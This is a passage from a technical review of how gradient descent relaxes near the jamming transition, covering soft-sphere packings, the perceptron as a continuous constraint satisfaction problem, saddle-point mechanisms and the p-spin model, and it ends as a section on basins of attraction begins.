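The exponents were measured on the assumption that τ approaches a finite value as the system grows. Nishikawa and colleagues found that it does in the Mari–Kurchan model, but that for ordinary disks and spheres at fixed packing fraction, τ kept growing as the logarithm of the number of particles. It grew the same way for disks at fixed contact number z, so scatter in z among small packings is not the cause.

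They traced the growth to how the last unbalanced forces are distributed. In a packing of 1,024 disks at φ = 0.7, these forces formed one pattern across the whole box, nearly identical to the isolated mode (their overlap was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match). In packings of 262,144 disks at φ = 0.6 or 0.8, the larger forces lay in many separate islands, which coincide with regions that have more contacts than average.

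Each island relaxes at its own rate, and the slowest one determines when the total energy reaches zero. The softest mode is then mostly confined to one island, while the others have modes of slightly higher frequency. If there are M islands and their relaxation times follow an exponential distribution with mean t₀, the slowest takes on average

t₀(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) ≈ t₀ ln M

for large M. With ten islands this is about 2.9t₀, and with a thousand it is about 7.5t₀. The measured distribution of τ at φ = 0.6 fits this picture well, with t₀ ≈ 2.9 at every system size and M growing as the number of particles to the power 0.77.

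The islands grow as φ approaches φ_J. At φ = 0.83, one island seemed to fill even the box of 262,144 disks. The logarithmic growth therefore appears only in systems much larger than an island, which become harder to simulate near jamming. Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that in ordinary space τ is undefined for an infinite system at any density below jamming, and that no exponent β can describe it. Their result also limits the derivation of 3.41, because the isolated mode extends over the whole system only when the system is no larger than one island.

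Olsson replied with simulations of up to about a million disks. He measured a relaxation time for each particle from the decay of the energy in its contacts. In one packing of a million disks at φ = 0.82, these times clustered around several values, one for each group of islands, and the slowest cluster matched τ. This confirms the account by Nishikawa and colleagues. But the average over all particles levelled off as the system grew, so Olsson proposed using this average to define β.

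He also found that islands are not the main reason why τ depends on system size. Packings of 16,384 disks at φ = 0.82 had a single relaxation time, and hence a single island, yet τ was still rising steeply with size. He attributes the rise to the random starting positions, which make the packing denser in some regions than in others. A larger box has room for larger uneven patches, and descent evens out the density over short distances but only partly over longer ones.

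Long shearing removes most of this unevenness before the descent begins. In packings from sheared starts, τ still varied somewhat with system size at φ = 0.838, but δz varied with it, and the points for different sizes fell on one curve of τ against δz. Packings from random starts deviated from that curve at sizes of about 32,768 disks or more. In the largest systems, the average relaxation time was about six times as long from random starts as from sheared starts at the same packing fraction. Olsson considers relaxation from random starts a flawed way to measure the exponent, and he considers the conclusions of Nishikawa and colleagues unnecessarily pessimistic.

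The two sides agree that there are several islands far below φ_J and a single island close to it. Olsson's average is a sensible way to define a critical exponent, but it does not measure when the descent ends, because the total energy cannot vanish until the slowest island has relaxed. The τ of Nishikawa and colleagues is the right quantity for that, although it grows slowly with size, by only about 2.3t₀ for each tenfold increase in the number of islands.

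Olsson's defence of τ applies to sheared starting configurations, whereas an optimiser usually starts from a random point. However, both size effects depend on distance. Islands relax separately because they lie far apart, and dense patches persist because particles cannot travel far. The Mari–Kurchan model has no such spatial structure, and its τ reaches a finite limit. The dispute therefore matters most for optimisation problems in which each constraint involves only a few neighbouring variables.

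### Relaxation above jamming

Saitoh and colleagues simulated packings of 131,072 disks below and above the transition. They sheared each packing by 1% in a single step, held the new shape and recorded how the shear stress relaxed under gradient descent. On both sides of φ_J, the stress stayed constant briefly and then fell as 1/√t. It eventually dropped to zero below φ_J but levelled off above it, because a jammed packing is a solid and can carry a permanent load.

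The plateau explains the 1/√t law. Saitoh and colleagues found that the squared force shear exerts on a plateau mode is proportional to the mode's curvature, so each mode releases about the same amount of stress as it relaxes. After a time t, only modes with curvature below roughly 1/t have yet to relax, and their share of the plateau is proportional to 1/√t. The 1/t decay of the energy from random starts is consistent with this law, because energy is proportional to the square of stress.

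The time at which the 1/√t decay ends differs greatly between the two sides:

- above φ_J it grows as (φ − φ_J)^(−1);
- below φ_J it grows as (φ_J − φ)^(−2.7).

Moving ten times closer to jamming thus lengthens the relaxation tenfold from above and about 500-fold from below, whereas at an ordinary phase transition the exponent is the same on both sides. The edge of the plateau sets the relaxation time above φ_J, as the relation λ* ∝ Δz² implies, and the isolated mode sets it below. This is the only mode whose coupling to shear grows with system size, even though Saitoh and colleagues prepared the packings without shear. They measured ω_min ∝ δz^1.47 for disks, so the relaxation time grows as δz^(−2.94), close to the scaling found from the stress.

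These times describe the response to a disturbance, whereas descent from a random start above φ_J first has to find a minimum. The comparison also works best for very small disturbances. Bessho, Kawasaki and Miyazaki (2026), in *Pre-yielding mechanical response near the jamming transition*, simulated packings of 1,156 disks and found that the response stops being proportional to the strain beyond a threshold that shrinks in proportion to φ − φ_J. At φ − φ_J = 10⁻⁴, the threshold for slow shear was a strain of about 0.002%. Saitoh and colleagues applied a much larger step of 1%, so linear theory may not describe their packings exactly at the densities closest to φ_J.

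Gradient descent can be slow even without a nearby jamming transition. In *Relaxation of quenched structural glasses*, Qu, Pan and Jin (2026) ran it on two models of glass that have no such transition, silica and a mixture of attracting particles. The energy still fell as a power law over a wide range of starting temperatures. They attribute this to the cage of neighbours around each particle, which repels the particle more and more steeply as it approaches the cage walls. A single particle among fixed neighbours gave a similar power law. The isolated mode therefore explains slow relaxation near jamming, but not in glasses in general.

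### Relaxation time and viscosity

The viscosity of a suspension, which is the shear stress divided by the shear rate, diverges as φ approaches φ_J from below. Ikeda and colleagues linked this divergence to the isolated mode. When a suspension just below jamming flows, its particles move mostly along that mode, and earlier simulations of hard spheres had shown that the viscosity is proportional to 1/ω_min². Relaxation time and viscosity would then diverge with the same exponent, and one could study the viscosity without any flow by running gradient descent and tracking the energy.

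Nishikawa and colleagues found that the link between viscosity and τ holds only up to a certain system size. At φ = 0.8, the viscosity stayed nearly constant as they enlarged the system, while τ kept growing logarithmically, probably because the viscosity averages over all the islands whereas τ reflects only the slowest. Close to φ_J, where one island fills the simulated box, the two quantities changed together. They infer that simulations reach the true viscosity only when the box is much larger than an island, which is very hard to achieve near jamming.

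Olsson's data do not support such severe size effects. For disks at packing fractions φ between 0.830 and 0.838, the pressure under steady shear depended on system size only in boxes less than about 100 small-disk diameters across. This limit did not grow with φ, although the correlation length should have grown about 2.5-fold over the same range. The result is reassuring for earlier measurements of the viscosity but, as Olsson acknowledges, hard to reconcile with the usual theory of critical points.

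Individual runs are less predictable than the averages. Hedström and Olsson relaxed packings of 4,096 disks from many points along one slow shear flow and compared each τ with the pressure when the shear stopped. At φ = 0.836 the pressure predicted τ closely. At φ = 0.841, nearer jamming, τ still rose and fell with the pressure, but with large random scatter. The scatter in log τ, relative to the pressure, grew as the square root of the distance the particles moved during the relaxation and shrank as one over the square root of the number of particles. The growth with distance is as if every short stretch of the path multiplied τ by a random factor. Near jamming, two descents from similar starting points can therefore take quite different times, especially in small systems.

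The link between viscosity and collective motion is also disputed. Simulations of 65,536 disks in *Slow and fast particles in shear-driven jamming* (Olsson, 2023) separate the flow into two processes. Most particles move slowly and in step with many others, while a small fraction move much faster and dominate the divergence of the viscosity. Hedström and Olsson note that the fast particles' motion is correlated only over short distances, so the viscosity need not come from a mode that spans the whole system.

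The theory of sheared suspensions that gives an exponent of 3.41 assumes such a spatially extended process. Simulations of sheared disks have generally given about 2.6 to 2.7, and Hedström and Olsson suggest that the theory fails for disks rather than needing a logarithmic correction. In three dimensions, relaxation from sheared starting configurations gives about 3.3, close to the theoretical value. But Olsson's preliminary simulations in three and four dimensions show the same division into slow and fast particles. This makes the agreement in three dimensions harder to explain if the extended mode is irrelevant to the viscosity.

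## The perceptron as a model of jamming

Islands and dense patches make the relaxation time of a packing hard to define, and both exist because particles interact only with their neighbours. In the perceptron, a simple classifier, every constraint involves every variable, so it has neither. It still has a jamming transition, and changing one parameter turns its landscape from convex to rugged. The perceptron is therefore a good model for testing whether descent near jamming is slow because the landscape is rugged.

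### Packings as constraint satisfaction

A continuous constraint satisfaction problem asks for values of N real variables x that meet M conditions

h_μ(x) ≥ 0, for μ = 1, …, M.

Gradient descent searches for a solution by lowering the energy

E = ½ Σ h_μ²,

where the sum runs over the violated conditions only. The energy is zero exactly when x is a solution. For spheres there is one condition per pair, h = r/σ − 1, and E is then the familiar energy of overlapping soft spheres. A contact is a condition that x violates or only just meets.

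A packing of 1,000 spheres has 3,000 coordinates and 499,500 pairs, and each pair gives one condition, that the two spheres not overlap. Only about 3,000 pairs touch at φ_J, so almost all of the conditions are met with room to spare. Compressing the packing adds no conditions but makes each one harder to meet. In a problem with random conditions, one can also add more of them, so the load α = M/N, the number of conditions per variable, plays the role of density. When N is large, a solution almost always exists below a critical load α_c and almost never above it. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, writes sphere packings, the perceptron and a single particle among random obstacles in this form.

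### The perceptron and its bias

A perceptron multiplies each of the N features of an input by a weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the sum as its label for the input. Training it means finding weights x that give the right sign for M examples. Let ξ_μ be the list of features of example μ, multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The perceptron then gets the example right if ξ_μ·x is positive. The general version has a bias σ, which in the perceptron is not a particle diameter:

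h_μ = ξ_μ·x/√N − σ ≥ 0, with |x|² = N.

The length of x is fixed, so x cannot meet the conditions just by growing or shrinking. The features are random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and the labels are also random, so the perceptron can only memorise the labels.

A positive σ requires every example to be classified correctly by a margin, and a negative σ tolerates small errors. A negative σ is no use for classification, but it turns the problem into a packing problem. Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, treat x as a point particle on the surface of an N-dimensional sphere and each example as a round obstacle. The condition h_μ ≥ 0 keeps the particle at least √(2N + 2√N σ) away from the centre of obstacle μ. Raising σ enlarges the obstacles, and raising α adds more of them.

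At σ = 0 each obstacle covers half the sphere. At σ = 0.5 it covers 69% and leaves a cap of 31%. The shortest arc between two points in such a cap stays inside it, and the same is true of the overlap of many caps. The solutions therefore form one convex region, and descent cannot get trapped outside it. At σ = −0.5 the obstacle covers only 31%, and the shortest arc between two allowed points can pass through it, so the allowed region is no longer convex and can break into separate pieces.

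Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida calculated the critical load in the 1980s. For a random x, the average squared violation of one condition is

v(σ) = (1 + σ²)Φ(σ) + σ exp(−σ²/2)/√(2π),

where Φ(σ) is the probability that a standard normal number is below σ. The critical load is

α_c = 1/v(σ),

the load at which the squared violations at a random point add up to N. For σ = 0 it is 2, so a perceptron can memorise two random examples per weight. For σ = 0.5 it is 0.961. For σ = −0.5 the formula gives 4.77, but it is only an upper bound when σ is negative, because the derivation assumes that the solutions have not split into groups.

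For σ < 0, Franz and Parisi find that the solutions form one connected set at low load but break up before α_c. For σ between about −2.05 and 0, they break up continuously into groups within groups. For more negative σ, they first separate abruptly, and the hierarchy of smaller groups appears only at higher load. The transition at α_c therefore lies in the phase with groups within groups for all σ < 0.

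### Why the sign of σ sets the number of contacts

As in a packing, there can be at most N contacts at the transition. Whether fewer are enough depends on the pre-stress part of the Hessian. For the perceptron, one can find the sign of this part by moving x slightly.

If there are fewer than N contacts, x can move by a small u perpendicular to x and to every contact's ξ_μ. This leaves ξ_μ·x unchanged at each contact but makes x slightly too long. Rescaling x to the sphere then multiplies each ξ_μ·x by about 1 − |u|²/2N. Close to the transition, ξ_μ·x/√N is close to σ at every contact. If σ is positive, the rescaling lowers ξ_μ·x, which deepens the violation and raises the energy. If σ is negative, it raises ξ_μ·x towards zero, which reduces the violation and lowers the energy.

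When σ < 0, descent therefore cannot stop at positive energy with fewer than N contacts, and the transition is isostatic, as it is for spheres. When σ > 0, descent can stop at positive energy with fewer than N contacts, as it can for ellipses. Folena and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the full spectrum of the Hessian.

In the convex case, the number of contacts per variable at the transition is α_cΦ(σ), which is 1 at σ = 0 and 0.665 at σ = 0.5. The same expression gives 1.47 at σ = −0.5, which exceeds the limit from contact counting and confirms that the formula for α_c is not exact there.

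### The exponents of spheres

Franz and Parisi solved the non-convex perceptron and found the same exponents γ and θ for small gaps and weak forces as for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, although the perceptron has only one particle and fixed obstacles. In *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017), Franz, Parisi and colleagues calculated how the critical behaviour emerges from both sides of the transition and conjectured that many other non-convex problems share it.

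Numerical results mostly support the theory. Franz and Parisi generated jammed configurations with 50 to 400 variables by local minimisation, and the distribution of weak forces followed the predicted law. *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition* (2015) found that the perceptron's exponents match those measured in sphere packings but may differ from the theoretical ones. A later finite-size study of spheres by Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues supports the theoretical values, so the discrepancy probably comes from the small size of the simulated systems.

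Franz and Parisi showed that having exactly N contacts is not enough to produce these exponents. They studied a variant in which x can have any length and each condition has its own random offset. Finding the largest possible σ is then a linear programming problem, which is always convex. The variant's transition is isostatic and marginally stable, but the densities of gaps and forces stay finite at zero. Its constraints are flat, unlike the surfaces of spheres, so opening a contact never increases σ.

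### Gradient descent on 256 variables

Hwang and Ikeda ran gradient descent on perceptrons with N = 256 and σ = ±0.5. Each run started from a random point on the sphere. At every step they subtracted 0.1 times the gradient from x and rescaled x to its fixed length. They stopped when the root-mean-square force per variable fell below 10⁻¹⁰.

For σ = 0.5, the energy decayed exponentially to zero at loads of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and stayed positive at 1.125. For σ = −0.5, it decayed exponentially to zero at loads of 3, 4 and 4.25, and stayed positive at 5. The curves look much the same in both cases. Descent removes nearly all the energy even in the convex problem without a solution. At σ = 0.5 and a load of 1.125, a random start has an energy of about 0.585 per variable, while the theoretical minimum is 0.0034.

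Scanning the load more finely gave the location of each transition and the number of contacts there:

| | σ = 0.5 (convex) | σ = −0.5 (non-convex) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sphere that one condition allows | 31% | 69% |
| α_c from the convex formula | 0.961 | 4.77 (upper bound) |
| Load at which descent stops reaching zero energy | about 1 | about 4.5 |
| Contacts per variable at the transition | 0.665 | 1 |
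| Curvature at the plateau edge at the transition | 0.034 | 0 |

The relaxation time peaked sharply at both transitions. Hwang and Ikeda define it as the time a run takes to meet the stopping rule. In the final stage the force decays as exp(−λ₁t), where λ₁ is the smallest non-zero curvature, so reducing it from order one to 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 23/λ₁, or 46 times the time constant τ = 1/(2λ₁).

They then computed the Hessian at the end of each run in which the energy reached zero. In both problems the relaxation time was proportional to 1/λ₁, run by run. The second-smallest curvature, λ₂, behaved like λ₁ in fast runs but decreased less than λ₁ as the runs became slower. The isolated mode of packings below φ_J thus also appears in the perceptron, and force balance explains it in the same way.

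To measure exponents at σ = −0.5, Hwang and Ikeda grouped the runs by their final number of contacts, with at least ten runs in each group. With δz the share of contacts missing per variable, they found

λ₁ ∝ δz^(2.55 ± 0.15) and λ₂ ∝ δz².

The power laws level off when about one contact is missing, because δz cannot get any smaller. At that point, doubling N reduces λ₁ about sixfold and λ₂ fourfold. Rescaling with the corresponding exponents makes the curves for different sizes coincide. λ₂ follows the same law as the plateau edge. Hwang and Ikeda take the much smaller λ₁ as a warning against stability analyses that treat the entries of the Hessian as unrelated.

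Larger perceptrons might give an exponent higher than 2.55, as the Mari–Kurchan model did close to jamming. One missing contact among 256 is 0.4% of the total, so these runs barely get that close.

Away from the transition, λ₁ was almost the same for N = 128 and N = 256 as long as descent reached zero energy. The time to find a solution at a fixed load therefore does not appear to grow with the number of variables, unlike the relaxation time of ordinary packings.

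### Slow descent in a convex landscape

The convex perceptron has no false minima, yet its relaxation time peaks just as sharply. Ruggedness is therefore not necessary for the slowdown.

The relaxation time can diverge without a plateau that reaches down to zero curvature. With 0.665 contacts per variable, about a third of the directions are exactly flat at the transition and do not slow descent. The plateau begins at (1 − √0.665)² ≈ 0.034, so its softest modes relax with a time constant of about 15. Only the isolated mode becomes arbitrarily soft. In sphere packings, marginal stability and a diverging relaxation time appear together. The relaxation time of the convex perceptron also diverges in the limit of large N, but the model is not marginally stable and has neither a hierarchy of basins nor power laws for gaps and forces.

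The isolated mode requires only one near-cancellation among the contact forces, which can happen whether there are N contacts or 0.665N.

Descent also slows as α approaches the convex transition from above. Above α_c there is a single minimum with positive energy, and the positive pre-stress described earlier gives the formerly flat third of the directions a small curvature. Folena and colleagues derive that this curvature is proportional to α − α_c, so τ grows as 1/(α − α_c). A large share of the modes is then slow, whereas below α_c only one is.

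Harukuni Ikeda's convex model of random linear equations is simple enough to solve completely, and its relaxation time diverges as 1/(1 − α), where α = M/N as before. He considers the model at a small temperature T:

1. A mode with curvature λ has a mean squared displacement of T/(λ − μ), where μ is an adjustable constant that keeps the total length of x fixed.

2. For α < 1, a share 1 − α of the modes has λ = 0, and these modes account for nearly all the length. This requires (1 − α)T/(−μ) = 1, so −μ = T(1 − α).

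3. The flat directions thus acquire an effective curvature of T(1 − α), which gives

   τ ~ 1/[T(1 − α)].

This time grows without limit as T goes to zero, whatever the load. It is the time thermal motion takes to wander across the set of solutions, and gradient descent without noise never moves along directions within that set. The softest modes that delay noiseless descent lie at the plateau edge, (1 − √α)². Their time constant is about 2/(1 − α)² near the transition, or 20,000 at α = 0.99.

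The solvable model therefore slows because its plateau reaches zero, while the convex perceptron at σ = 0.5 slows because of its isolated mode. The solvable model has no isolated mode because its conditions are equations. They all remain active throughout the descent, so the descent cannot select a set of contacts whose forces nearly cancel.

### Exact equations in infinite dimensions

In infinitely many dimensions, the combined effect of a particle's neighbours is a random force with well-defined statistics. Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions*, study the equations for soft spheres and, in an appendix, the similar equations for the perceptron. The equations describe the gap h(t) between one typical pair of particles. This gap changes under the pair's own repulsion, the random force, and a memory term that represents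 how the surroundings react to the pair's earlier motion. The statistics of the random force and the strength of the memory are averages over all gaps, so one has to solve for them and the motion together.

Manacorda and Zamponi solved the last stage of the descent below jamming by assuming that the memory fades quickly. The solution, which is consistent with this assumption, depends on a single number c, the final number of contacts divided by the isostatic number. It gives three results:

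- The Hessian of the final packing follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, with a share 1 − c of zero modes. Earlier simulations had suggested this, and the equations now prove it from the dynamics.
- A packing that receives a small push does not return fully to where it was. A share 1 − c of the initial response remains forever, because nothing pushes back along the zero modes.
- The memory fades as exp[−(1 − √c)²t], and only as t^(−3/2) if c = 1.

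The decay rate in the last result is the curvature at the plateau edge, so it does not account for the full slowdown near jamming. The calculation misses the isolated mode because it describes the density of modes for infinitely many particles, to which a single mode adds nothing. A push in a random direction also puts almost none of its energy into the isolated mode.

At the end of the descent all the remaining overlaps belong to the isolated mode, so the full equations should describe the slow decay of the energy. Nobody has yet derived this decay from them, and Folena and colleagues list the exponent of τ among the main open problems of the theory.

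The late-stage solution does not determine c either, since c depends on the whole descent, so it cannot locate φ_J. Manacorda and Zamponi tried to solve the equations numerically from the start of the descent, but their methods became unreliable within about ten time units. As the particles come to rest, the random force stops changing, and the matrix used to generate it becomes almost impossible to invert accurately.

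They instead simulated a single particle descending in energy among fixed random obstacles, which obeys the same equations as many spheres in the limit of infinite dimension. The simulations covered 2 to 22 dimensions, with density defined as the packing fraction multiplied by 2^d/d. At a density of 1, the energy decayed exponentially to zero. At a density of 3, it levelled off at a positive value. The transition occurred at 2.1 ± 0.2, which corresponds to about 4.2 for many spheres.

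Spheres with thermal motion become a glass only at a density of 4.8, so in many dimensions descent jams at densities where a thermal fluid still flows. The particle also travelled farther as the density rose towards the transition, because it started at a higher energy and crossed several valleys before it reached zero. In a thermal fluid, particles travel less far as the density rises.

### Which solutions gradient descent finds

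In a non-convex problem, gradient descent starts to fail at a load below α_c, the load above which no solutions exist. Folena and colleagues call the range between these two loads the hard region, where zero-energy solutions exist but gradient descent gets trapped before finding one. The relaxation time diverges at the lower end of this range, so the peak near α = 4.5 in Hwang and Ikeda's runs marks the limit of gradient descent rather than α_c. At σ = −0.5, α_c is somewhat below 4.77, so the hard region is probably narrow there.

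Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, developed a way to calculate α_c that allows for the full hierarchy of groups of solutions. They approximated the hierarchy with 100 levels and tracked a quantity analogous to pressure, whose inverse falls linearly to zero at α_c. For a type of two-layer network with rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs), the calculated α_c is 2.934 when groups are ignored, 2.664 with one level of groups, and 2.650 with the full calculation.

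Annesi and colleagues also compared gradient descent with the structure of typical solutions, those picked uniformly at random, of the non-convex perceptron. The overlap x·x′/N measures how similar two solutions are. For some ranges of σ and α, the overlaps of typical solutions have a gap, meaning that some intermediate values don't occur. Where there is no gap, an algorithm called incremental approximate message passing provably finds solutions for α up to α_c. Gradient descent stops finding solutions at a value of α below α_c, whether or not there is a gap.

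The gap between typical solutions therefore does not determine where descent fails. Annesi and colleagues suggest that descent moves toward highly atypical solutions and fails when these become inaccessible. Something similar seems to happen in perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1, where typical solutions have an overlap gap at every load, yet algorithms succeed at moderate loads because they find a rare, dense cluster of solutions. For continuous weights the evidence is weaker, because the same methods predict a threshold that simple algorithms easily pass.

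The threshold also depends on the loss function. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) reports that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, has a much higher threshold than another algorithm on the same perceptron. The gradient of the squared violation used for packings vanishes as soon as x reaches the edge of a solution region, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy keeps moving x further inside. No one has proved whether any algorithm can reach α_c throughout the non-convex range.

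A related model gives clearer evidence that gradient descent can find solutions even after typical solutions have split into groups. *Dynamical mean field theory for confluent tissues models and beyond* (Kamali and Urbani, 2023) studies random quadratic equations in N unknowns, a simplified model of tissues whose cells fill space completely. The constraints are all equalities, so the equations for the dynamics are much easier to solve than those for spheres. As the target value of the quadratic equations rises, typical solutions split into groups before solutions disappear. Gradient descent from random starts still reached zero energy beyond the point where they split.

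One reason may be that the calculation behind the groups does not determine whether the solutions are disconnected. Kent-Dobias points out that a single connected region with a complicated shape can give the same result as many separate pieces. He therefore counts two kinds of sphere that fit into the perceptron's solution region. The first has a fixed radius and touches just enough boundaries to be wedged in place, and the second grows until one more boundary stops it. Joining the centres of these spheres gives a network that follows the shape of the region. He finds from the ratio of the two counts that the network is tree-like in some ranges of σ and α and full of loops in others, where a path can go around an obstacle on more than one side.

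## Saddle points and slow descent above jamming

Below φ_J, the isolated mode determines how long the last stage of descent takes. Above φ_J, a descent from a random start must first find one of an enormous number of minima. In Manacorda and Zamponi's simulations of a single particle among obstacles, unjammed runs came to rest fairly quickly, while jammed runs seemed to drift towards a minimum logarithmically in time. Charbonneau and Morse confirmed many of those findings in the Mari–Kurchan model (*Jamming, relaxation, and memory in a structureless glass former*, 2023). With logarithmic drift, each tenfold increase in running time brings the same amount of progress, so a run that stops at a fixed cutoff may still be far from its minimum.

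One explanation attributes this slowness to saddle points that the descent passes, and it does not require soft modes in the final packing.

### Borders of basins

Kurchan and Laloux proposed the saddle mechanism in *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics* in the mid-1990s, mainly for spin glasses. Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of points from which gradient descent leads to it. Gradient descent from a point exactly on the border between two basins stays on the border and ends at a local minimum of the border, which is a saddle with one downhill direction. The border therefore has basins of its own, one for each such saddle, and descent along the borders between those basins ends at saddles with two downhill directions. The construction continues up to the maxima, where every direction is downhill.

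In many dimensions, almost all points lie close to a border between basins of attraction, though hardly any lie exactly on one. In a three-dimensional cube of side 1, 73% of the volume is more than 0.05 away from every face. In 3,000 dimensions the share is 0.9³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁷. The same is true of the borders of the borders, so a random start lies close to a long sequence of them. Descent then moves towards a saddle with many downhill directions, then away towards one with fewer, and so on. This requires no heat because descent never has to cross a barrier.

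Near a saddle, a displacement a along a direction of curvature −λ grows as a(0) exp(λt). If it starts at about 1/N, it reaches order one after a time of roughly (ln N)/λ. The logarithm is small even for large N, so the delay is long only if λ is small. A slightly negative curvature can therefore slow descent as much as a slightly positive one.

Kurchan and Laloux argue that the slopes between saddles are usually gentle. A path from a minimum to a maximum passes through about N saddles, one for each additional downhill direction, and climbs a total energy proportional to N. A typical step between neighbouring saddles therefore has an energy difference of order one, however large the system. They also derive a minimum time for each step. The quickest way down from one point to another, a distance D away and lower by ΔE, has a constant slope ΔE/D. Under gradient descent the speed equals the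 slope, so the trip takes at least

D²/ΔE.

If the two points differ in a finite fraction of their coordinates, D² is proportional to N. If ΔE also grows more slowly than N, the time grows without limit as N increases.

The argument assumes a smooth landscape and infinitely many variables. Packings have finitely many variables, and their curvature jumps when contacts change.

### Slow descent with only two minima

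In the simplest spin glass that Kurchan and Laloux consider, descent can be slow even though there are no false minima. The N spins are real numbers s_i with Σ s_i² = N, and the energy is −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, where the couplings J_ij are random. The only minima are two opposite points along the top eigenvector of the matrix J. The border between their basins is the set of points where s₁, the component along that eigenvector, is zero.

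A random start has s₁ of about 1, while a minimum has s₁ = √N, so the start is very close to the border. For an infinite system, Kurchan and Laloux calculate that after a long time t the lowest curvature is −3/(4t) and the share of downhill directions falls as t^(−3/2). The energy per spin is then 3/(8t) above the minimum. Because the lowest curvature approaches zero, s₁ grows only as t^(3/4) and takes a time of order N^(2/3) to reach √N. Leaving out constants, that is 100 for a thousand spins and 10,000 for a million.

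### The p-spin model and its threshold

The spherical p-spin model is the standard example of a rugged landscape. (Here p is the number of spins in each interaction, not the pressure.) For p = 3 the energy is

E = −Σ J_ijk s_i s_j s_k,

with the sum running over all triples of spins and the same constraint on their length. The number of minima grows exponentially with N.

At energy per spin e, the curvatures at a typical point on the descent have a semicircular distribution from 3(e_th − e) to −3(e_th + e), where e_th = −√(4/3) ≈ −1.155 is the threshold energy. Lowering the energy shifts the semicircle towards positive curvatures without changing its shape. A random start has e = 0, so half of the directions curve downwards. At e = −1 only about 3% do. At e_th the lower edge reaches zero, and typical stationary points change from saddles into minima.

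Minima at the threshold are marginally stable because their curvatures extend continuously down to zero. The density of curvatures λ rises from zero as √λ, as it also does below the plateau in packings above φ_J.

Descent from a random start approaches the threshold energy but does not get below it in any time independent of N. Ros (2025) notes in *High-dimensional random landscapes* that mathematicians have now proved this. Getting closer to the lowest energy requires thermal jumps over barriers with heights proportional to N, which take time exponential in N.

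Kurchan and Laloux also use this to explain why descent ends at marginal stability. An infinite system never gets far from the borders between basins of attraction, so it always has some downhill directions, and the lower edge of its curvature spectrum approaches zero from below.

### Counting downhill directions in packings

Bautista and Corwin tested whether packings descend in the same way. They simulated 16 to 128 harmonic spheres in two to five dimensions, mostly at 1.07φ_J, with 100 random starts for each system. At every step of the descent they computed the Hessian and counted its negative eigenvalues. The average share of downhill directions fell steadily and followed a stretched exponential,

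I(t) = exp{−[(t + t₀)/τ]^k},

where τ is a fitted time scale, not the relaxation time of the final decay, and t₀ allows for a start that is already partway down. With k = 1 this is an ordinary exponential. A smaller k means that the decline slows down more as it proceeds. The last column of the table follows from the fitted formula.

| System | Variables | k | Growth of t + t₀ as I falls from 10% to 1% |
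|---|---|---|---|
| Packings at 1.07φ_J, two to five dimensions | 32–640 | 0.22–0.32 | 9- to 23-fold |
| 128 disks at φ_J | 256 | 0.16 | 76-fold |
| p-spin model, 20 spins | 20 | 0.55 | 3.5-fold |
| p-spin model, 1,000 spins | 1,000 | 0.65 | 2.9-fold |

By this measure, packings lose their last downhill directions far more slowly than the p-spin model does, especially at φ_J. Bautista and Corwin still conclude that the same mechanism slows both systems, because the same type of curve fits both.

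They also split the force into parts along directions of positive and negative curvature. The positive part was larger, as the saddle picture predicts, since descent approaches a saddle along the positive directions and escapes along the negative ones.

However, much of this result would hold for any descent that slows down. Since dE/dt = −|∇E|², differentiating once more shows that the average curvature along the force, weighted by the squared force, is

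−½ (d²E/dt²)/(dE/dt).

This average is positive whenever the energy falls at a decreasing rate, including in a simple bowl with no saddles. Kurchan and Laloux use the same relation to predict more specifically that if the energy decays more slowly than an exponential, the average must approach zero, so the force comes to point along nearly flat directions. If the excess energy falls as 1/t, the average curvature is 1/t. Separating the force only by the sign of the curvature does not test this prediction.

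### Five explanations for the difference from the p-spin model

Bautista and Corwin tested five explanations for why k is so much smaller in packings, but none accounts for the difference.

- **Too few variables.** The saddle argument assumes infinitely many variables. But k differed by only about 0.05 between the smallest and largest packings, with no sign of a rise towards 0.65.
- **Not mean-field.** In the p-spin model the distribution of curvatures shifts without changing shape. In packings the shape changes too, mostly early in the descent. The change shrinks in higher dimensions, but it is still large in seven.
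- **Jumps in the curvature.** Denser packings make and break fewer contacts on the way down. Compressing them raised k to a peak of about 0.4, after which it fell again. The highest densities, at more than twice φ_J, are not physical.
- **A non-smooth energy.** They replaced the contact force with a smooth Gaussian repulsion and held the particles together with a harmonic well. For 128 particles in two dimensions k was 0.25, about the same as for disks.
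- **Local interactions.** In the Mari–Kurchan model, where random shifts remove the spatial structure, k was between 0.22 and 0.26 for 1,000 disks.

The last test removes locality but keeps the interactions sparse, because a particle in the Mari–Kurchan model still touches only a few others. In the p-spin model, every spin interacts with all the rest. The non-convex perceptron would be a natural way to separate the effects of locality and sparseness, since each of its constraints involves every variable.

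Bautista and Corwin suspect that the difference lies in the number of saddles. In a random start, particles pile up in clusters that can break apart in many ways, which creates many saddles with many downhill directions. At low energy the particles have little room to move, so there may be few saddles with only one or two downhill directions. The p-spin model has no such asymmetry. Bautista and Corwin have not tested this idea.

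Bautista and Corwin's data are consistent with the saddle mechanism but do not establish it. According to the fit, about 40% of the directions curve downward in a random start of 128 disks. A minimum has no such directions, so their share must fall during the descent, whatever slows it. A stretched exponential with three parameters fits many slow processes, including a sum of ordinary exponentials with widely different rates. They did not locate the saddles, but took the number of negative eigenvalues at each point on the path as the index of the nearest saddle, which assumes that a saddle is nearby. The largest packings had 640 variables, far from the limit in which the theory holds.

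### Smooth basins and inaccurate optimisers

The saddle mechanism also requires the borders of the basins to be smooth enough to have borders of their own. Several groups had reported fractal basins, whose borders stay jagged at every scale, but Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, traced these reports to numerical error.

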